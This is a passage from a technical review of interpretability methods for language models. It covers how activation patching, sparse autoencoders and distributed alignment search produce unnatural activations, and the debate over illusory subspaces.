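so the new point is outside the disc. More generally, swapping between c + (u1, u2) and c + (v1, v2) gives c + (u1, v2), which is outside whenever u1² + v2² is greater than r². The proof doesn't say how often this happens. If the points are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random swaps leave it.

A set is safe if every swap between two of its members gives another member. Grant and colleagues show that a safe set must contain every combination (t1, t2, …) of coordinate values that occur separately in its members. We can build the combination by starting with a member that has t1, copying in t2 from a member that has it, then t3, and so on. Every swap gives another member, so the combination is in the set. If the set is also convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

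This is again the positivity condition from causal inference. The box must also align with the directions the researcher swaps. If natural activations fill a square, swapping their horizontal or vertical coordinates always produces a point inside the square, but patching along a diagonal can produce one outside it.

### How far common methods depart

Grant and colleagues measured three widely used methods on Llama language models:

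- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researcher puts the rewritten activation back into the network.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns which directions to swap between two runs so that the output changes in the way a hypothesis predicts.

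Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their published conclusions wrong.

The Earth Mover's Distance compares whole sets of activations, so it cannot show which ones are unusual. Grant and colleagues therefore also used measures for single activations, such as the distance from an activation to a flat surface fitted through its nearest natural activations.

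*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions are from natural activations, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 0.22 between two sets of natural activations and 1.99 between natural activations and reconstructions. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 2.60 and 6.91. Putting the reconstructions into the larger model also made it worse at predicting text, raising its loss by 0.20. A researcher who edits one feature of a reconstruction should therefore compare the result with the unedited reconstruction, because some of the change in output comes from the autoencoder's errors.

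### Harmless and pernicious departures

An unnatural activation does no harm if what makes it unnatural has no effect on the later layers. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to everything that follows a layer. A departure from natural activations is harmless to a claim about the output if adding it to natural activations never changes the output.

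They give another case in which two quantities inside a network rise and fall together, but the later layers use only the sign of the second. Patching can then combine a high value of the first with a low positive value of the second. This pair never occurs naturally, but it produces the same output as a natural pair.

Whether a change to an activation is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. Adding a vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the output of the matrix multiplication unchanged, but it can still change the individual products that the multiplication adds up, which would mislead a researcher studying those products.

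Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it undermines the claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. They construct a small network to show how this can happen. One layer passes four numbers to three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

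The score is the sum of the three units, and the network predicts class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average activation for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
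| Class A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch changes the prediction to class A in both cases. In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that she had found how the network represents class A.

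The problem in case 2 is harder to see because unit 1 is also active for one of the natural class A activations. But the unit is on here only because h4 is 0.5, and h4 is always 0 in class A. As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest checking which ReLU units the patch switches on. That check would catch case 1 but miss case 2.

They also suggest projecting patched activations onto the convex hull of the natural activations for class A. This removes the change of prediction in case 1, which they take as confirmation that the change came from leaving the distribution. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the projected point is the average in the table's last row. That point is inside the hull, but no input produces it, and the network assigns it to class B. Replacing either class A activation with their average would therefore also change the prediction, so an average can be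 a poor replacement even when it comes from the right class.

Some effects of a patch appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can favour a third class, C. After the patch in case 1, the network predicts class A if the signal is below 0.75 and class C if it is above. With natural activations, it predicts class C only if the signal exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weak signals would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that nobody can test every context.

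They offer an approximate test for harm. It projects the patched activation onto a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations of the intended class. It then adds the difference between the patched activation and its projection to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes. They warn that the test can fail, especially when there are dormant changes, and acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide whether a departure is harmful to a given claim.

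### Training the intervention to stay close

Since harm is hard to detect, Grant and colleagues try to reduce all departures. They use the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced earlier. Suppose that DAS swaps the number of objects from one run into another and leaves their colour alone. The target, h_CL, is the average of natural activations that have the new number and the old colour. The loss for a patched activation ĥ is

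½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In an experiment with a language model of 7 billion parameters, they added a small multiple of this loss to the usual DAS objective. The patched activations moved closer to natural ones, and the model gave the predicted answer as often as before.

The clearest figures come from artificial data with ten classes, two features that determine the class and 16 noise features. In this experiment, the counterfactual latent loss applied only to the directions that DAS treats as causal. Training DAS on the output alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.032 along the two class-determining features and an accuracy of 99.7%. Training it on the counterfactual latent loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%.

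The new loss also did better when DAS was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Over 30 training runs, accuracy in this test tended to be lower when the distance was larger, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But on the fitted line, a reduction in distance from 0.032 to 0.007 corresponds to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point.

The target is again an average, and the average of class A in the ReLU example shows that the network may process an average differently from every activation that went into it. Grant and colleagues say that staying close lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

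### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Two years earlier, Makelov and colleagues had described how DAS itself could find a hidden pathway. To patch along one direction v from input A into a run on input B, the researcher computes

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where v has length 1, act_B is the activation on B, and p_A and p_B measure how far the two activations extend along v.

A direction v can appear to carry information when it combines two unrelated directions. The first is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the inputs but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but has the same value on all real inputs. Because v contains both, replacing the activation's component along v when the inputs differ in the disconnected direction also moves the activation along the dormant one.

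Their small example turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and returns y = 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Suppose we patch activations from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1. Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which outputs 5. Patching along the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally gives (3, 2, 1), which outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both patches succeed, but the second works through h2, which is zero on every real input.

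They then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name Mary and John, describe John giving something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. The model usually completes them with "Mary". They patched the information about which name came first, to make the model answer "John". Earlier researchers had traced this information through the network and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Using DAS, they still found a direction there, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the table, a fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

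| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

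The MLP direction lost most of its effect when they removed its disconnected part, so they call it illusory. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, and they concluded from further experiments that the model really uses it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test can also reject good directions. In the small example, Makelov and colleagues consider h3 faithful. Removing the part of h3 that doesn't affect y leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so h3 would count as illusory too.

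The same calculation leaves the supposedly illusory direction with 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1, as the original code does, restores the full effect for both directions, because y depends on only one direction of the activation. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the result for h3 even worse. With or without rescaling, the test does not distinguish the faithful direction from the supposedly illusory one in this network. The approximate test that Grant and colleagues later proposed doesn't either. The natural activation for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5), and the two patched activations differ from it by (−4, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, −4). Adding either difference to any activation leaves y unchanged, so both patches would count as harmless.

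Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. They argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to the MLP direction in GPT-2, because a similar rotation there would have to mix separate components of the network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference because several components often share a task, and three shifts of this size would together change the answer. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return the second fact's answer, whatever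 the question. This criticism is sound for that experiment but doesn't apply to the one with names.

The first row of the table is the strongest evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view. Copying everything the MLP computed did not move the model towards the other name, so the MLP does not contribute the 46.7% shift in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues recognise that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that so many MLP layers would. Wu and colleagues reply that such hidden structure would be an interesting fact about the network. That is true, but the 46.7% shift would still mislead a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 normally picks a name.

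### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place in the network, which requires no training.

Patching an activation along one direction can affect the output more than copying the whole activation. Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) between two runs, and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either coordinate. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by about 1.207. The excess comes from the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. If the output instead depended only on the second coordinate, copying the whole change would do nothing, but patching along the direction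 halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still raise the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this second pattern.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual objective rewards larger effects. In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 places, each a part of the sentence at a particular layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places it changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small. When they trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

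They also tested CDAS, a recent version of DAS that tries to reproduce all the next-token probabilities of the second run. It still changed the output at 3,720 places where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. So a realistic output doesn't prove that the activation that produced it was natural.

This check measures only the size of an effect. In Makelov and colleagues' small example, the direction they call illusory would pass because it has exactly the same effect as copying the whole activation.

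### Thresholds for unusual activations

Patching software has begun to check for unnatural activations. Nadaf's library fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations, calculates the Mahalanobis distance of every patched activation from it, and flags distances above 2. The library labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the reward by less than 10% of the original gap between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise.

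A cut-off of 2 makes sense for a single number, since about 5% of normally distributed values are more than two standard deviations from the average. But the average of D² over natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so D grows as dimensions are added. The two reward models Nadaf studied have 4,096-dimensional activations. If these are normally distributed, nearly all have a D between 62 and 66. The default cut-off would flag all of those but pass the average activation, which has a D of 0.

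The label would then depend entirely on the second threshold. Every patch with a sizeable effect would count as pernicious, even though the researcher is looking for such effects. A dormant change would count as harmless because it has no effect in the context she tested.

Neither fixed threshold is justified, but the researcher can set the first one from data. She can calculate D for natural activations that she did not use to fit the distribution, then flag patched activations whose D exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of those values, much as Burger did with nearest-neighbour distances. She needs more than 4,096 natural activations to estimate the covariances without further assumptions. Nadaf used 695 pairs of answers for each model, which would supply only 1,390 activations if she took one from each answer.

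### Moving edited activations back

Other recent work tries to repair edited activations. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from the middle layer of a language model, and they use it for steering. Steering adds a vector to the activations to make the language model write about a topic or in a certain manner, but strong steering often makes the text incoherent. After adding the vector, they mix the activation half and half with random noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps.

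They tested this on 500 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder and on three personality traits. In both tests, the repaired activations gave more fluent text at the same steering strength, which suggests that some of the incoherence came from unnatural activations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, repairing unedited activations raised the prediction loss by 0.05, a quarter of the increase from the autoencoder.

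*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar benefit from following the shape of the natural activations. The experiment steered a language model's belief about the mean of a distribution between 300 and 700. Moving the activations in a straight line produced predictions that matched no distribution of the intended kind. Moving them along a curve fitted through natural activations kept the predictions much closer to the target.

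These repairs have the same drawback as conditional replacement when used to measure influence. The diffusion model may change other features to fit the edited one, so the researcher can no longer attribute the whole change in output to the feature she edited. The model also handles one token at a time, so an activation that is natural for one token can still conflict with those at surrounding tokens. The researcher must also choose how much noise to add, since more noise lets the model correct more but preserves less of the original edit.
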